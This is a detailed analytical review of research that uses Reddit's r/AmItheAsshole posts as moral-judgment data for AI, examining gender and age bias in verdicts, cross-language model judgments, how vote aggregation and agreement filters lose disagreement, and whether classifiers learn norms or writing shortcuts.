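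To separate the explanations, Betti and colleagues paired each man's post with a woman's post about a similar situation, where they could find one. They trained a model to guess the narrator's gender from the text, randomly swapping words such as "wife" and "husband" so that it couldn't rely on them. A second model turned each post into a list of numbers, arranged so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two posts could form a pair only if both models rated them as close, they had the same general topic, and the narrators' ages were within five years of each other. The estimated effect of gender is the average difference within the pairs:

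effect = (1/*N*) × Σ [*Y*(man) − *Y*(woman)],

where *N* is the number of pairs and *Y* is 1 if the forum blamed the narrator and 0 if it didn't.

When Betti and colleagues paired only very similar posts, the effect was small and not significant. A looser standard gave them 699 pairs, in which the forum blamed the men 6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). People who read 100 of these pairs rated 63 as similar. The gap was 3 points in those 63 pairs and 30 points in the rest. Betti and colleagues concluded that poor matches had produced most of the remaining effect and that the forum had no general bias against men. They still saw some bias on only one topic, friendship and relationships.

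This is good evidence that much of the raw gap comes from what men and women post about, but weaker evidence that no bias exists. The result for the similar pairs is based on about 60 pairs, and its confidence interval of −10 to 16 points includes both zero and the entire raw gap of about 14 points. The 699 pairs give a tighter limit of about 10 points, but they cover only the 6% of the men's posts for which a woman had told a comparable story.

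The study also matches posts on their text, which reflects how the writer tells the story as well as what happened. If men tend to describe the same quarrel more bluntly than women, and bluntness loses them votes, matching would tend to pair a blunt man's post with a blunt woman's, and the comparison wouldn't show the votes men lose this way. The study therefore compares men and women who tell similar stories in similar ways, not necessarily those who behaved in the same way.

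Both kinds of result matter for training. Even if no commenter is biased, a model trained on raw AITA posts can learn that an "M" in the narrator's brackets predicts YTA, because male narrators get that verdict more often in the data. The model might then give a man a worse verdict than a woman for identical conduct.

Hou and colleagues tested whether commenters judge narrators differently when the two are alike. Men and women often comment on the same post, which makes it easier to separate their reactions from the effect of the story itself. The regression also controlled for each commenter's general tendency to blame narrators. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender. The effect was 5.43 points when the narrator and the opponent were of different genders, and it disappeared when they were of the same gender. This looks like siding with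 one's own gender, but people choose which threads to join, and those who comment on a post may already sympathize with its narrator.

A small effect like this can still tilt the verdicts if the commenters are mostly of one gender. Women wrote 81% of the comments in this sample, so a female narrator would get the same-gender advantage in 81% of comments and a male narrator in 19%. The difference is 62% of 3.18, or about 2 points in the woman's favor. In a dispute between a man and a woman, it would be a little over 3 points. An even mix of commenters would remove the tilt even if each commenter remained as lenient toward their own gender. Betti and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of this size, and they say their method couldn't account for leniency toward one's own gender.

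Similarity in age had a weaker effect. Hou and colleagues measured the age gap as a ratio, so 20 and 30 are as far apart as 40 and 60. Commenters were about 1 point more likely to clear a narrator when this ratio shrank by a factor of 1.5, such as when a 20-year-old judged another 20-year-old rather than a 30-year-old. The effect was strongest among young commenters and no longer significant by age 38. Because so many commenters are in their twenties, older narrators may be at a slight disadvantage.

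Betti and colleagues tested De Candia's finding about gender but not the one about age. They used age to form their pairs and did not estimate its effect. Narrators over 21 may get harsher verdicts because commenters expect more of them, or because having spouses, employees and children gives adults more opportunities to behave badly.

### Judges in other countries and languages

Hendrycks and colleagues drew their annotators from the US, Canada and Great Britain. To check whether the labels depended on culture, they had English-speaking annotators in India relabel the short everyday scenarios in the test set. Ten people judged each scenario, and the majority's answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings.

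The high figure may be consistent with the differences that Santy and colleagues found, because the two teams chose their material in opposite ways. The short ETHICS scenarios avoid divisive subjects and had already passed the four-out-of-five agreement filter, whereas Santy and colleagues looked for situations likely to divide people. Indians and Americans could agree about nearly every clear case and still disagree about many contested ones.

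The Indian check also left out the long AITA posts, where a reader has to know what a wedding guest or an adult child owes to others. It used the majority answer of ten annotators, so a scenario on which they split six to four would count as full agreement. The annotators were English-speaking workers on an American website, and their views may be closer to American views than those of most Indians are.

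AITA offers little basis for comparing judgments across languages. Reagle cites an estimate that 97% of Reddit's posts and comments are in English, with a few European languages making up most of the rest. Among the site's advice forums, only those on law have much presence in other languages, with forums in Spanish, French and Dutch. Reagle adds that scholars have mostly treated advice columns as an English-speaking, middle-class tradition. Yudkin and colleagues surveyed 510 Americans and found that AITA and the wider public tend to condemn the same kinds of conduct, but the survey doesn't show whether people in other countries would condemn them too.

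The forum's language may also become a less reliable sign of where its judges come from. In 2024, Reddit announced that it was expanding automatic translation to dozens of new countries so that people could read and write in their own language on any forum. An English comment in a future dataset could therefore have been translated from the words of someone in Brazil or Germany. That would make the pool of judges more diverse, but researchers could no longer assume that a norm expressed in English comes from an English-speaking country.

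Researchers lack verdicts from readers in other languages, but they have tested whether models judge differently in those languages. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) collected 847 highly rated AITA posts and had DeepSeek R1 translate them into Chinese. Five models then judged both versions. On posts that the forum had labeled YTA, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, both Chinese models, blamed the narrator less often in Chinese, with a drop of more than 20%. Claude 4.0 Sonnet's verdicts stayed about the same.

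Chinese text may lead a model to apply norms it learned from Chinese sources, or the translation may have softened the posts. A translator that makes a rude remark sound natural in Chinese may also make it sound milder. The question put to the models, whether the person "acted like an asshole", also has no exact Chinese equivalent. Li and colleagues acknowledge another problem: DeepSeek R1 was both the translator and one of the judges. All five models read the same Chinese text, so Claude's stability counts against the translation alone having changed the verdicts, though some models may be more sensitive to a change of tone.

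Translating the Chinese posts back into English would help separate these explanations. If a model stayed lenient on the retranslated posts, the translation probably lost something, but if it returned to its original verdicts, the language itself is more likely the cause.

If a model judges the same post differently in English and Chinese, the forum's labels can't be used to determine which verdict is right for a Chinese reader, because they record what a mostly English-speaking audience thought. A model that clears a narrator in Chinese may be failing to detect bad behavior, or it may be correctly predicting that people in China would excuse it.

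Datasets made in other languages avoid the translation problem. Li and colleagues mention CMoralEval, a moral test for Chinese language models, and UniMoral, which covers several languages. They report that moral judgments vary considerably between languages in studies with such tests, but object that the dilemmas in these studies are simpler than real conflicts. To compare norms across cultures on conflicts like AITA's, researchers would need long first-person stories written in each language, with verdicts from readers who share the narrator's language and from readers who don't.

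## What is lost when many votes become one label

A dataset loses its judges' disagreements if its makers reduce the votes on each post to one answer, even when the judges come from every age group and country. The makers can keep only the most common verdict, record how the votes were split, or throw out the posts on which people disagree.

### Eight votes, treated three ways

Suppose the post about the nurse with the early-morning blender gets eight votes, the median per post in Scruples, with five for NTA and three for YTA. The majority label is NTA, while the label distribution is 62.5% NTA and 37.5% YTA. The filter for the long posts in ETHICS requires at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, so it would discard this post.

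The majority label has weak support here. If the eight voters are a random sample of the forum's readers, the standard error of the NTA share (its typical sampling error) is

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 8) ≈ 0.17.

It is quite possible that readers as a whole are evenly split. If they were, one side or the other would still lead by at least five to three in 73% of samples of eight votes. Reducing the standard error of the vote share to 0.05 would take about 94 votes.

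| Votes (NTA–YTA) | Majority label | Label distribution | ETHICS filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–3 | NTA | 62.5% / 37.5% | discards the post |
| 8–0 | NTA | 100% / 0% | discards the post (too few votes) |
| 125–75 | NTA | 62.5% / 37.5% | discards the post |
| 195–5 | NTA | 97.5% / 2.5% | keeps it as "not wrong" |

All four posts get the same majority label. The label distribution separates the divided posts from the clear ones, but it is identical for votes of 5–3 and 125–75. Only the raw counts show that the larger vote is much better evidence of what readers think.

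The standard error is also valid only if people vote independently. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested what happens when people can see how others voted. They gave 2,159 people two AITA dilemmas each and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then saw how the forum had divided, without any of the commenters' arguments, and everyone answered again. Those who saw the split switched verdicts or lost confidence in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% among those who didn't see it. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Where confidence had room to rise, it rose in 25.9% of cases with that information and 8.6% without it.

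These participants were not commenting on Reddit, but AITA commenters can often see earlier verdicts too. If their judgments shift in the same way, eight votes provide less information than eight independent opinions, and 0.17 understates the error.

Even the full vote counts don't show how sure people were. Five hesitant NTA votes and three emphatic YTA votes give the same distribution as five emphatic NTA votes and three hesitant YTA votes. Chen and colleagues had a language model classify comments as certain or uncertain. The majority usually sounded more certain when the minority was smaller than about 30%, but when the split was nearly even, either side could sound more certain.

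### A divided public or an unsure model

A classifier usually produces one probability for each verdict. Lourie and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.5 for NTA is ambiguous. It could be a confident prediction that half of all readers would choose NTA, or it could reflect complete uncertainty about which verdict readers would agree on.

The ambiguity comes from the model's last step. The model computes a raw score *z*ⱼ for each verdict *j*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

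*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it throws the total away. Lourie and colleagues keep it. They set *α*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) and use these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible label distribution. The expected share for a verdict is *α*ⱼ / *A*, where *A* is the sum of the *α*'s, so it equals the softmax probability. The size of *A* shows how sure the model is of that share. The standard deviation of a verdict's share, if its expected value is *m*, is

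√(*m*(1 − *m*) / (*A* + 1)).

To train such a model, Lourie and colleagues score it by the probability it gave to the votes that people actually cast. They treat the votes as the result of two random steps: the Dirichlet distribution produces a label distribution, and *N* people then vote according to it. If *Y*ⱼ of them choose verdict *j*, the probability of the whole count is

P(*Y*) = [*N*! / Πⱼ *Y*ⱼ!] × [Γ(*A*) / Γ(*N* + *A*)] × Πⱼ [Γ(*Y*ⱼ + *α*ⱼ) / Γ(*α*ⱼ)],

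where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole. This is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution.

The table compares two invented predictions for the nurse's post, with only NTA and YTA available.

| Prediction (*α* for NTA, *α* for YTA) | What it expresses | Expected NTA share | Probability of a 5–3 vote | Probability of an 8–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | readers are divided | 0.5 | 21% | 0.5% |
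| 0.1, 0.1 | readers mostly agree, but on an unknown verdict | 0.5 | 2.3% | 39% |

A 0.5 probability of NTA can mean that voters will probably split, or that they will probably agree but the model can't predict on which verdict. If eight votes come out five to three, training favors the first prediction, and if all eight are NTA, it favors the second. A softmax model can't represent these two predictions separately. At 0.5, it gives a 5–3 vote for NTA a probability of 22% and an 8–0 vote for NTA 0.4%, whichever prediction led to the 0.5.

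Both predictions also give any single vote a probability of 50%. A majority label is in effect a single vote, so a model trained only on majority labels gets no evidence about which prediction is right. It needs at least two votes on some posts to learn the difference.

Training on the full votes instead of majority labels helped only slightly in practice. Lourie and colleagues measured cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the verdicts people chose. Using the full votes lowered it from 1.043 to 1.027 for their best model, only about 5% of the way to the estimated best score of 0.735. Simple label distributions did as well as the Dirichlet method on this measure. Counting every vote as a separate training example did slightly worse than majority labels, probably because a few posts with thousands of votes dominated the training.

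### Estimating the best attainable score

One person is a poor guide to how a crowd will divide, though developers usually compare a model's score with a person's. Lourie and colleagues instead imagine an oracle that knows what share of all potential voters would choose each verdict on a post, but not which of them will vote. Even the oracle makes mistakes. If 62.5% of readers favor NTA, eight random voters will produce an NTA majority only 65% of the time, a tie 21% of the time, and a YTA majority 14% of the time.

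Nobody has the oracle's knowledge, so its score has to come from the votes themselves. Lourie and colleagues begin by fitting one Dirichlet distribution to all the posts, which describes how divided posts typically are. They then update it for each post by adding the post's own votes to the parameters, so that *α*ⱼ becomes *α*ⱼ + *Y*ⱼ. Eight votes move the estimate a little from the typical pattern, while 2,000 votes largely determine it. Last, they average the oracle's penalty over the label distributions that remain plausible for each post:

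*s* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ E[ Σⱼ (*Y*ᵢⱼ / *N*ᵢ) log *p*ᵢⱼ ].

Here *n* is the number of posts, *p*ᵢⱼ is the unknown share of readers who would choose verdict *j* on post *i*, and E is the average over the updated Dirichlet distribution.

Lourie and colleagues call the result the BEST score. They also calculated it on Scruples's test posts for macro F1, which measures how well a model predicts majority labels and gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. The BEST score was 0.707, and people scored 0.490. A model that matched people could therefore still improve a lot, until it reached 0.707 and had nothing left to learn from these labels, even though a perfect score is 1.

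In simulations where the true value was known, the estimate was off by at most 0.6% for data like Scruples and by at most 3.1% when each example had only three votes. But the method assumes that votes on a post are independent, and the simulations used the same assumptions about how people vote. If early comments influence later ones, the final split depends partly on luck, which nobody could predict from the post alone, and the real ceiling would be lower than 0.707.

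### What the agreement filter removes

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ETHICS to test basic moral knowledge, and said that its examples are not meant to be ambiguous dilemmas. Their filter suits that purpose. With 95% agreement among 100 independent votes, the standard error is only about two percentage points, so hardly any labels would misstate the majority view.

Posts with clear answers are the ones people least need help with. A narrator whom 97% of readers would find blameless could probably have gotten the same answer from any friend. Someone deciding whether to skip a relative's wedding is more likely to face reasonable arguments on both sides, and a filter that keeps only clear verdicts discards a post like that even if 10,000 people voted on it. A high score on the remaining posts shows that a model recognizes obvious cases, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles contested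 ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues published a separate, unlabeled set of about 1,000 contested posts, on which agreement was between 40% and 60%. They used it to test whether a model is less certain about contested posts than about clear ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested post gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50%.

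| Model | AUROC on contested posts | Accuracy on the ordinary commonsense test |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 56% | 85.1% |
| BERT-large | 58% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69% | 90.4% |

All three models judged clear cases well but were poor at identifying unclear ones, as one would expect after training on posts that nearly always had a clear answer. The models date from 2019 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but a newer model trained on the same filtered posts would also have no examples of disagreement to learn from.

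Both datasets leave out a large group of posts. If the nurse's post had drawn 500 votes for NTA and 300 for YTA, it would have been too divided for the main dataset and not divided enough for the contested one.

### Filtering by verdict

In 2022, the artist Morry Kolman and the developer Alex Petros built a website, Are You the Asshole, to show how much filtering the training data can change a model's judgments. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on AITA posts paired with comments. They trained one copy on comments with any clear verdict, another only on comments that blamed the narrator, and the third only on comments that cleared the narrator.

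Tech Brew's *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?* says that the last two copies learned from different posts. But the makers' own description, *Are You The Asshole Training Data*, says that they sorted individual pairs of posts and comments, so the same post can appear in both sets. One model would get the nurse's story five times with NTA replies, and another would get it three times with YTA replies.

Judging by Kolman and Petros's examples, the model trained on blame produced criticism of almost anything. When a narrator described making soup for a sick friend, its reply was YTA, followed by "that's some bullshit soup advice right there". Its reply to someone who had saved a child from drowning accused them of wanting praise. Kolman and Petros picked these examples because they were funny, so the examples don't show how often the model responded this way. But the filter had left only comments that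 blamed the narrator in the training data, so a new story could affect only the reasons in a reply, not the verdict.

Kolman and Petros filtered the neutral set more subtly, keeping a comment only if it opened with a verdict code. They kept "YTA and it's not even close" but dropped "Well I think YTA because". This probably removed many of the more hesitant comments, and with them some of the evidence that a case was difficult.

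### How models handle disagreement

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of models' verdicts with that of the forum's. They collected 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, and kept only NTA and YTA verdicts. To make it harder for models to rely on memory, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's usual phrasing. They asked the same model three times whether each retelling looked like an AITA post, and kept the 7.2% that it never recognized. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments.

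Ten models from six families judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, the gap is the difference between two shares:

gap = |share of people who found the conduct acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|.

The average gap between models and people was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models. A "council", which drew its answers at random from all the models, had the smallest gap, 0.22. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, it reached about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gave one verdict 84% of the time.

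Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not reveal what it has learned about disagreement, because a model could correctly predict that readers would split 55 to 45 and still give the more popular verdict every time. The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34, although the model itself hadn't changed. Researchers could instead ask the model directly what share of readers would choose each verdict.

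The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. Russo and colleagues gave 100 people questions about the content of one version or the other, and the answers matched 86% to 92% of the time. Some details may therefore have changed, and a small detail can decide a close case. The retellings did have the benefit of nearly removing a difference in how well models fit the forum's verdicts. On the original posts, the fit was much worse when over 90% of commenters blamed the narrator than when over 90% cleared the narrator.

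Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, such as autonomy or honesty, and grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values with the help of five annotators. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models relied on them far more.

| | People | Models | Models with the proposed remedy |
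|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions in the models' or people's top ten values | 35.2% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| Mentions of autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% | not given |
| Diversity of values (0 = one value only, 1 = all equally common) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Some of this difference may be stylistic. The models were told to give a concise explanation as impartial evaluators, while commenters wrote however they liked. A commenter who writes "your kids come first" and a model that writes "autonomy and care must be balanced" differ in style as well as in values.

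The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, uses a Dirichlet distribution for a different purpose. Russo and colleagues counted how often people mentioned each value, then adjusted these frequencies for each topic, so that disputes about children and disputes about work could involve different values. For every human judgment of a dilemma, they drew a random profile of a few weighted values and told the model to judge by it. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas.

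Random profiles would make a model's verdicts more varied even if the values in them were meaningless, and more variety automatically reduces the gap on evenly split dilemmas. But profiles based on six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, which suggests that the specific values do matter. The gap also depended heavily on a parameter that controls how far topics may differ from the overall frequencies. It was 8 points at the chosen setting and between 11.6 and 18.2 at the other four. On 300 new dilemmas, the remedy reduced the gap from 24 points to 11, which is probably a better estimate of its effect.

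Most people who ask for advice see only one reply, so Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single answer. A hundred participants each compared five merged answers with ordinary ones and preferred the merged answer 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but about 258 choices out of 500 could easily occur by chance. Participants did rate the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale.

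Several of the study's counts are inconsistent. An earlier version, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), reports that 63% of the judgments were NTA and 27% YTA. The published version reverses these figures, probably by mistake, since the earlier order matches the forum's usual lean toward the narrator. In either order they add up to only 90%, although the study kept only these two verdicts. In both versions, NTA and YTA made up 98.6% of verdicts, compared with 84% in the Scruples sample. The published version also gives an average of 42 replies per dilemma, but its totals work out to about 30 before filtering and 32 after.

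The even spread of agreement is harder to explain. Each of five equal bands, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%, contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. That is unlikely to happen by chance, and a balanced sample can't have been chosen after filtering, because the 1,618 dilemmas are all of the 7.2% of posts that passed the filter. The average gap of 0.22 depends on how many dilemmas are contested, so it may not hold for AITA posts in general. The finding that the gap grows as agreement falls is less affected by these problems, because it compares dilemmas within the study.

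### Modeling individual judges

A label distribution records how many people dissented but not who they were. A 5–3 split could mean that most voters found the case difficult, or that two groups with firm and opposite norms both voted. A majority label can hide a group altogether. If a tenth of the voters are older and always disagree with the rest, the label will almost never reflect their view.

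Some researchers have therefore tried to predict each commenter's verdict separately. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) used 210,000 verdicts by about 13,000 AITA commenters. Its models took as input a post's title and information drawn from the commenter's other comments.

| Test verdicts come from | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering NTA |
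|---|---|---|
| posts and commenters that also appear in training | 86.1% | 70% |
| familiar posts, new commenters | 86.0% | 70% |
| new posts, familiar commenters | 66.5% | 71% |

The model's score barely fell when it was tested on new commenters, but it fell 20 points on new posts. The model seems to have learned mostly how each thread voted, which works well for predicting the verdicts of new commenters in the same thread. On new posts, none of the five methods was more accurate than always answering NTA, and the most accurate reached 69.6%. Their macro F1 scores, which give NTA and YTA equal weight, were slightly above the baseline, at 53 to 56 compared with 50.

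The models predicted verdicts on family conflicts better than verdicts on conflicts between coworkers or strangers. Plepi and colleagues take this as a sign that personal information helps most when the people in conflict are close. But a model whose only information about each commenter was an ID number showed much the same pattern, so family conflicts may just be easier to predict.

*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022) focused on 30 very active commenters. Its model retrieved a commenter's past comments on similar topics, favoring those with moral vocabulary, and learned which comments to weigh most. It reached a macro F1 of 61.05, compared with 58.61 for a model given only the situation.

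Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tested which personal information is most useful for predicting a commenter's verdict in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*. They sorted commenters' remarks about themselves into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships. None of these categories worked as well as choosing from everything a commenter had written. On new posts, five earlier comments on similar subjects gave 71.4% accuracy and five random ones gave 67.1%, in data where about 70% of verdicts are NTA. Using 30 similar comments instead of five lowered the accuracy.

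What a person wrote about a similar conflict helps a little in predicting their verdict, and their age or gender seems to help less. Henderson and colleagues cite studies that found differences between demographic groups, but also a study of eight datasets in which age, gender, politics, income and education together explained only a limited part of the disagreement. All these experiments used fairly small models, and a current model that could read a commenter's whole history might do much better. But a system that predicts a stranger's moral opinions from old comments could also be used for surveillance. Plepi and colleagues warn against this and recommend letting people opt out.

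### Whose disagreement the votes describe

Even a perfect record of the forum's votes describes only the forum. Lourie and colleagues caution that one community's norms may not suit another, and Russo and colleagues note that their data probably reflect Anglo-American culture. Suppose 80% of readers who care mostly about harm would clear the narrator who skipped her grandfather's memorial service, but only 20% of readers who also value loyalty and authority would. If three-quarters of the forum's voters belong to the first group, 65% of voters will write NTA. In a town where only 40% of people belong to that group, 44% would, so the forum's majority verdict would be a minority view there.

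If researchers knew which group each voter belonged to, they could reweight the votes to match the town, as pollsters do. AITA rarely provides that information, and the weak results from demographics suggest that age and gender would not be enough. Collecting more votes from the same readership wouldn't help, because it would only make the 65% estimate more precise.

This objection is a good reason to name the community when reporting its verdicts, but it doesn't favor the other two treatments. A majority label comes from the same voters and also hides the 35% who disagreed, and an agreement filter keeps the cases on which those voters agreed. Label distributions do carry a risk of their own, because percentages look like an opinion poll. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment knew the figures came from AITA users, and many still changed their judgments.

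## Whether trained classifiers learn norms or writing cues

A classifier that predicts AITA verdicts well may have learned the forum's norms, but it may also have learned a shortcut, a feature of the text that predicts the label without bearing on the moral question. If narrators who ignored a roommate's requests happened to write shorter posts, a model could label the nurse with the blender at fault simply because her post is short.

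Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from small models such as BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Their scores are outdated as measures of what models can do, but they are still useful evidence about the datasets, because any shortcut a weak model can find is also available to a strong one.

### How researchers look for shortcuts

The usual method is to give a model too little information to judge the conflict and see how well it still predicts the verdict. A style-only model gets measurements such as sentence length and the number of commas. A word-count model gets the words, and perhaps short phrases, but not the order of events. Other models get only part of the post, such as its title, as in Plepi and colleagues' work on individual commenters.

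A high score from such a model shows that a cue exists, but the cue may be morally relevant, as when the word "lying" predicts blame. A low score shows only that this model detected no strong cue in these measurements.

Adversarial filtering makes the test harder without changing the model. Researchers remove the examples that are easy for simple models, on the theory that many of them can be solved with shortcuts, and test the model on the rest.

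### Style and word counts in Scruples

Lourie and colleagues ran style-only and word-count models on both parts of Scruples. The scores below are macro F1 on the test sets, with all verdicts weighted equally.

| Model | Long posts | Pairs of short actions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 0.161 | 0.342 |
| Random guesses in proportion to the labels | 0.191 | 0.505 |
| Length only | – | 0.483 |
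| Style only | 0.162 | 0.524 |
| Best word-count model | 0.229 | 0.643 |
| BERT | 0.216 | 0.720 |
| RoBERTa | 0.305 | 0.746 |
| RoBERTa trained on the full votes | 0.302 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |

The style-only model used text length, sentence length and variety, vocabulary range, punctuation, and parts of speech. On long posts, it did no better than always answering NTA, which rules out any punctuation habit strong enough to predict the verdict.

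A classifier that scores no better than always answering NTA may still have learned a weak writing cue. Always answering NTA scores 0.161, which implies that NTA won on about 67% of the posts. Suppose long sentences raised the chance of a YTA verdict from 25% to 40%. A model that learned this pattern would still answer NTA every time, because NTA would still be the most likely verdict, so its score would not change.

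Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found one such weak cue, post length, in posts from the same six months. They kept only NTA and YTA posts with at least 20 comments, and weighted the two verdicts equally in training. A model given only a post's word count reached a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.55, while random guessing would score about 0.50. The style-only model in Scruples also used length, so it probably had some information about the verdict that its score didn't reflect.

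Lourie and colleagues report the same cross-entropy, 1.609, for all the style and word-count models on long posts. Cross-entropy scores a model's probabilities (lower is better), so it should reflect even weak cues. But a model gets 1.609 by giving each of the five verdicts a probability of 20%, so the figure can't show whether style helped. A model that ignored the post and always predicted the forum's overall vote shares would get roughly 1.13, assuming that votes split the same way in busy and quiet threads. On the same posts, BERT got 1.081, and even RoBERTa's best score of 1.027 was only about a quarter of the way from 1.13 to the best attainable score of 0.735.

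On long posts, the best word-count model beat BERT, but this doesn't show that BERT was only counting words. The word-count model used complement naive Bayes, which compensates for rare labels. It probably predicts ESH or NAH more often than BERT does, which helps its macro F1 score.

Words matter much more in the pairs of short actions, where the word-count model closed about half the gap between guessing and the best model. Lourie and colleagues conclude that models can learn simple ethical judgments and mainly struggle with complicated stories. The pairs are also easier because random matching often sets a serious act against a trivial one.

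The word cues are mixed. In the training pairs, annotators picked the action as the less ethical one in 132 of 180 cases when its main verb was "lying" and in 92 of 110 when it was "ruining", and both verbs are reasonable clues. But they also did so in 162 of 246 cases when the verb was "helping". The analysis looked only at the verb, and many of those titles are presumably about *not* helping someone, so a model that learned from these counts that helping is bad would have learned how people phrase AITA titles.

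None of these tests examines how a narrator builds a story, such as whether the excuse comes before the offense or whether the narrator reports what the other party said. RoBERTa's lead over the word-count models could come from recognizing such patterns or norms, and we can't tell which from the scores.

### The hard test in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from part of their test data. The table shows percent accuracy on the commonsense section of ETHICS.

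| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging, which ignores word order | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3, given a few examples but not fine-tuned | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |

BERT-base falls from 86.5% to slightly below chance on the hard test. The way Hendrycks and colleagues built that test makes the drop difficult to interpret, so it isn't clear evidence that the model learned only shortcuts.

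The researchers trained two small models, compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on 80% of the examples and measured the errors on the other 20%. After five rounds with different splits, every example had an error score from both models. The examples with the highest average error became the hard test, and the normal test is a sample of the rest. This makes the normal test easier than a random sample and the hard test harder, so scores would drop somewhat from the normal test to the hard one even if a model used no shortcuts.

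Wrong labels also collect in the hard test, which contains 3,964 of the section's 21,759 examples, or 18%. If 5% of all labels were wrong and the filter moved all of those examples to the hard test, mislabeled examples would make up 27% of that test. A model that applied every norm correctly would then score only 73%. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a further round of agreement checks for the normal test but not for the hard one, which could widen the gap between the two.

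The filter also disadvantages models that resemble the two used for filtering. BERT-base is closely related to one of them and likely makes many of the same mistakes. GPT-3 is not closely related to either, and it lost only seven points. Its score may have fallen less because it was never fine-tuned on ETHICS and so never learned the dataset's shortcuts, or because the filter had selected examples that are hard for BERT and its relatives. Filtering with an unrelated model would help separate these explanations. If BERT-base still fell to chance, shortcuts would be the more likely cause.

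Word averaging gives clearer evidence of word cues. It scores above chance on the normal test and below chance on the hard one, so words that usually point to the right answer must often point to the wrong one on the hard test. Some of these cues may be fair, since "stole" usually describes something wrong, and a test full of exceptions lowers the score of a model that has learned this.

These scores also combine the short scenarios with the long AITA posts, so they don't show how well any model did on the posts alone.

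Hendrycks and colleagues also tested how small changes in wording affected BERT-base. The model assigned a 55% probability of wrongdoing when the narrator "advised Lauren" to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool", 46% when Lauren became Ruth, and 37% when "her" replaced the name. These changes should not affect the verdict. Changing "advised her" to "commanded her" raised the probability to 63%. The researchers also treat this as sensitivity to framing, but a command puts more pressure on someone than advice does, so some increase is justified. The error is the 37% for "advised her", because the advice was wrong too. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such changes affect the model's answer.

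### Predicting a verdict and detecting one

Reports of how well models "predict moral judgment on Reddit" often mix two tasks. In one, the model reads a post and predicts how the forum will judge it. In the other, it reads a comment and works out which verdict the commenter has already given.

In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) used BERT to classify both posts and comments. They grouped YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH, and removed the verdict codes from the comments. Botzer and colleagues had also trained a version of BERT on comments.

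| Task | Trained by | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the verdict from the post | Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | 62% | about 75% |
| Detect the verdict in a comment | Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | 86% | about 66% |
| Detect the verdict in a comment | Botzer and colleagues | 89% | about 64% |

Detecting a verdict takes much less moral knowledge. Anyone who reads "You had every right to shut the door" can tell that the commenter sides with the narrator, without knowing anything about salespeople. Botzer and colleagues say that their model classifies the commenter's judgment, not the poster's morality. The words most typical of negative comments in their data include "you", "because" and "suck". But a word-count model reached only 72%, so the task takes more than spotting a few words.

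The model's 62% accuracy on posts is below the 75% it would get by always clearing the narrator, but Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues trained it to give both verdicts equal weight. It also scored 62% on a test with equal numbers of each verdict, where guessing would give 50%, so it had learned to tell them apart to some extent. On the ordinary test, 38% of its verdicts against narrators were correct, compared with 25% for picking posts at random. BERT also processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the ends of many posts were cut off.

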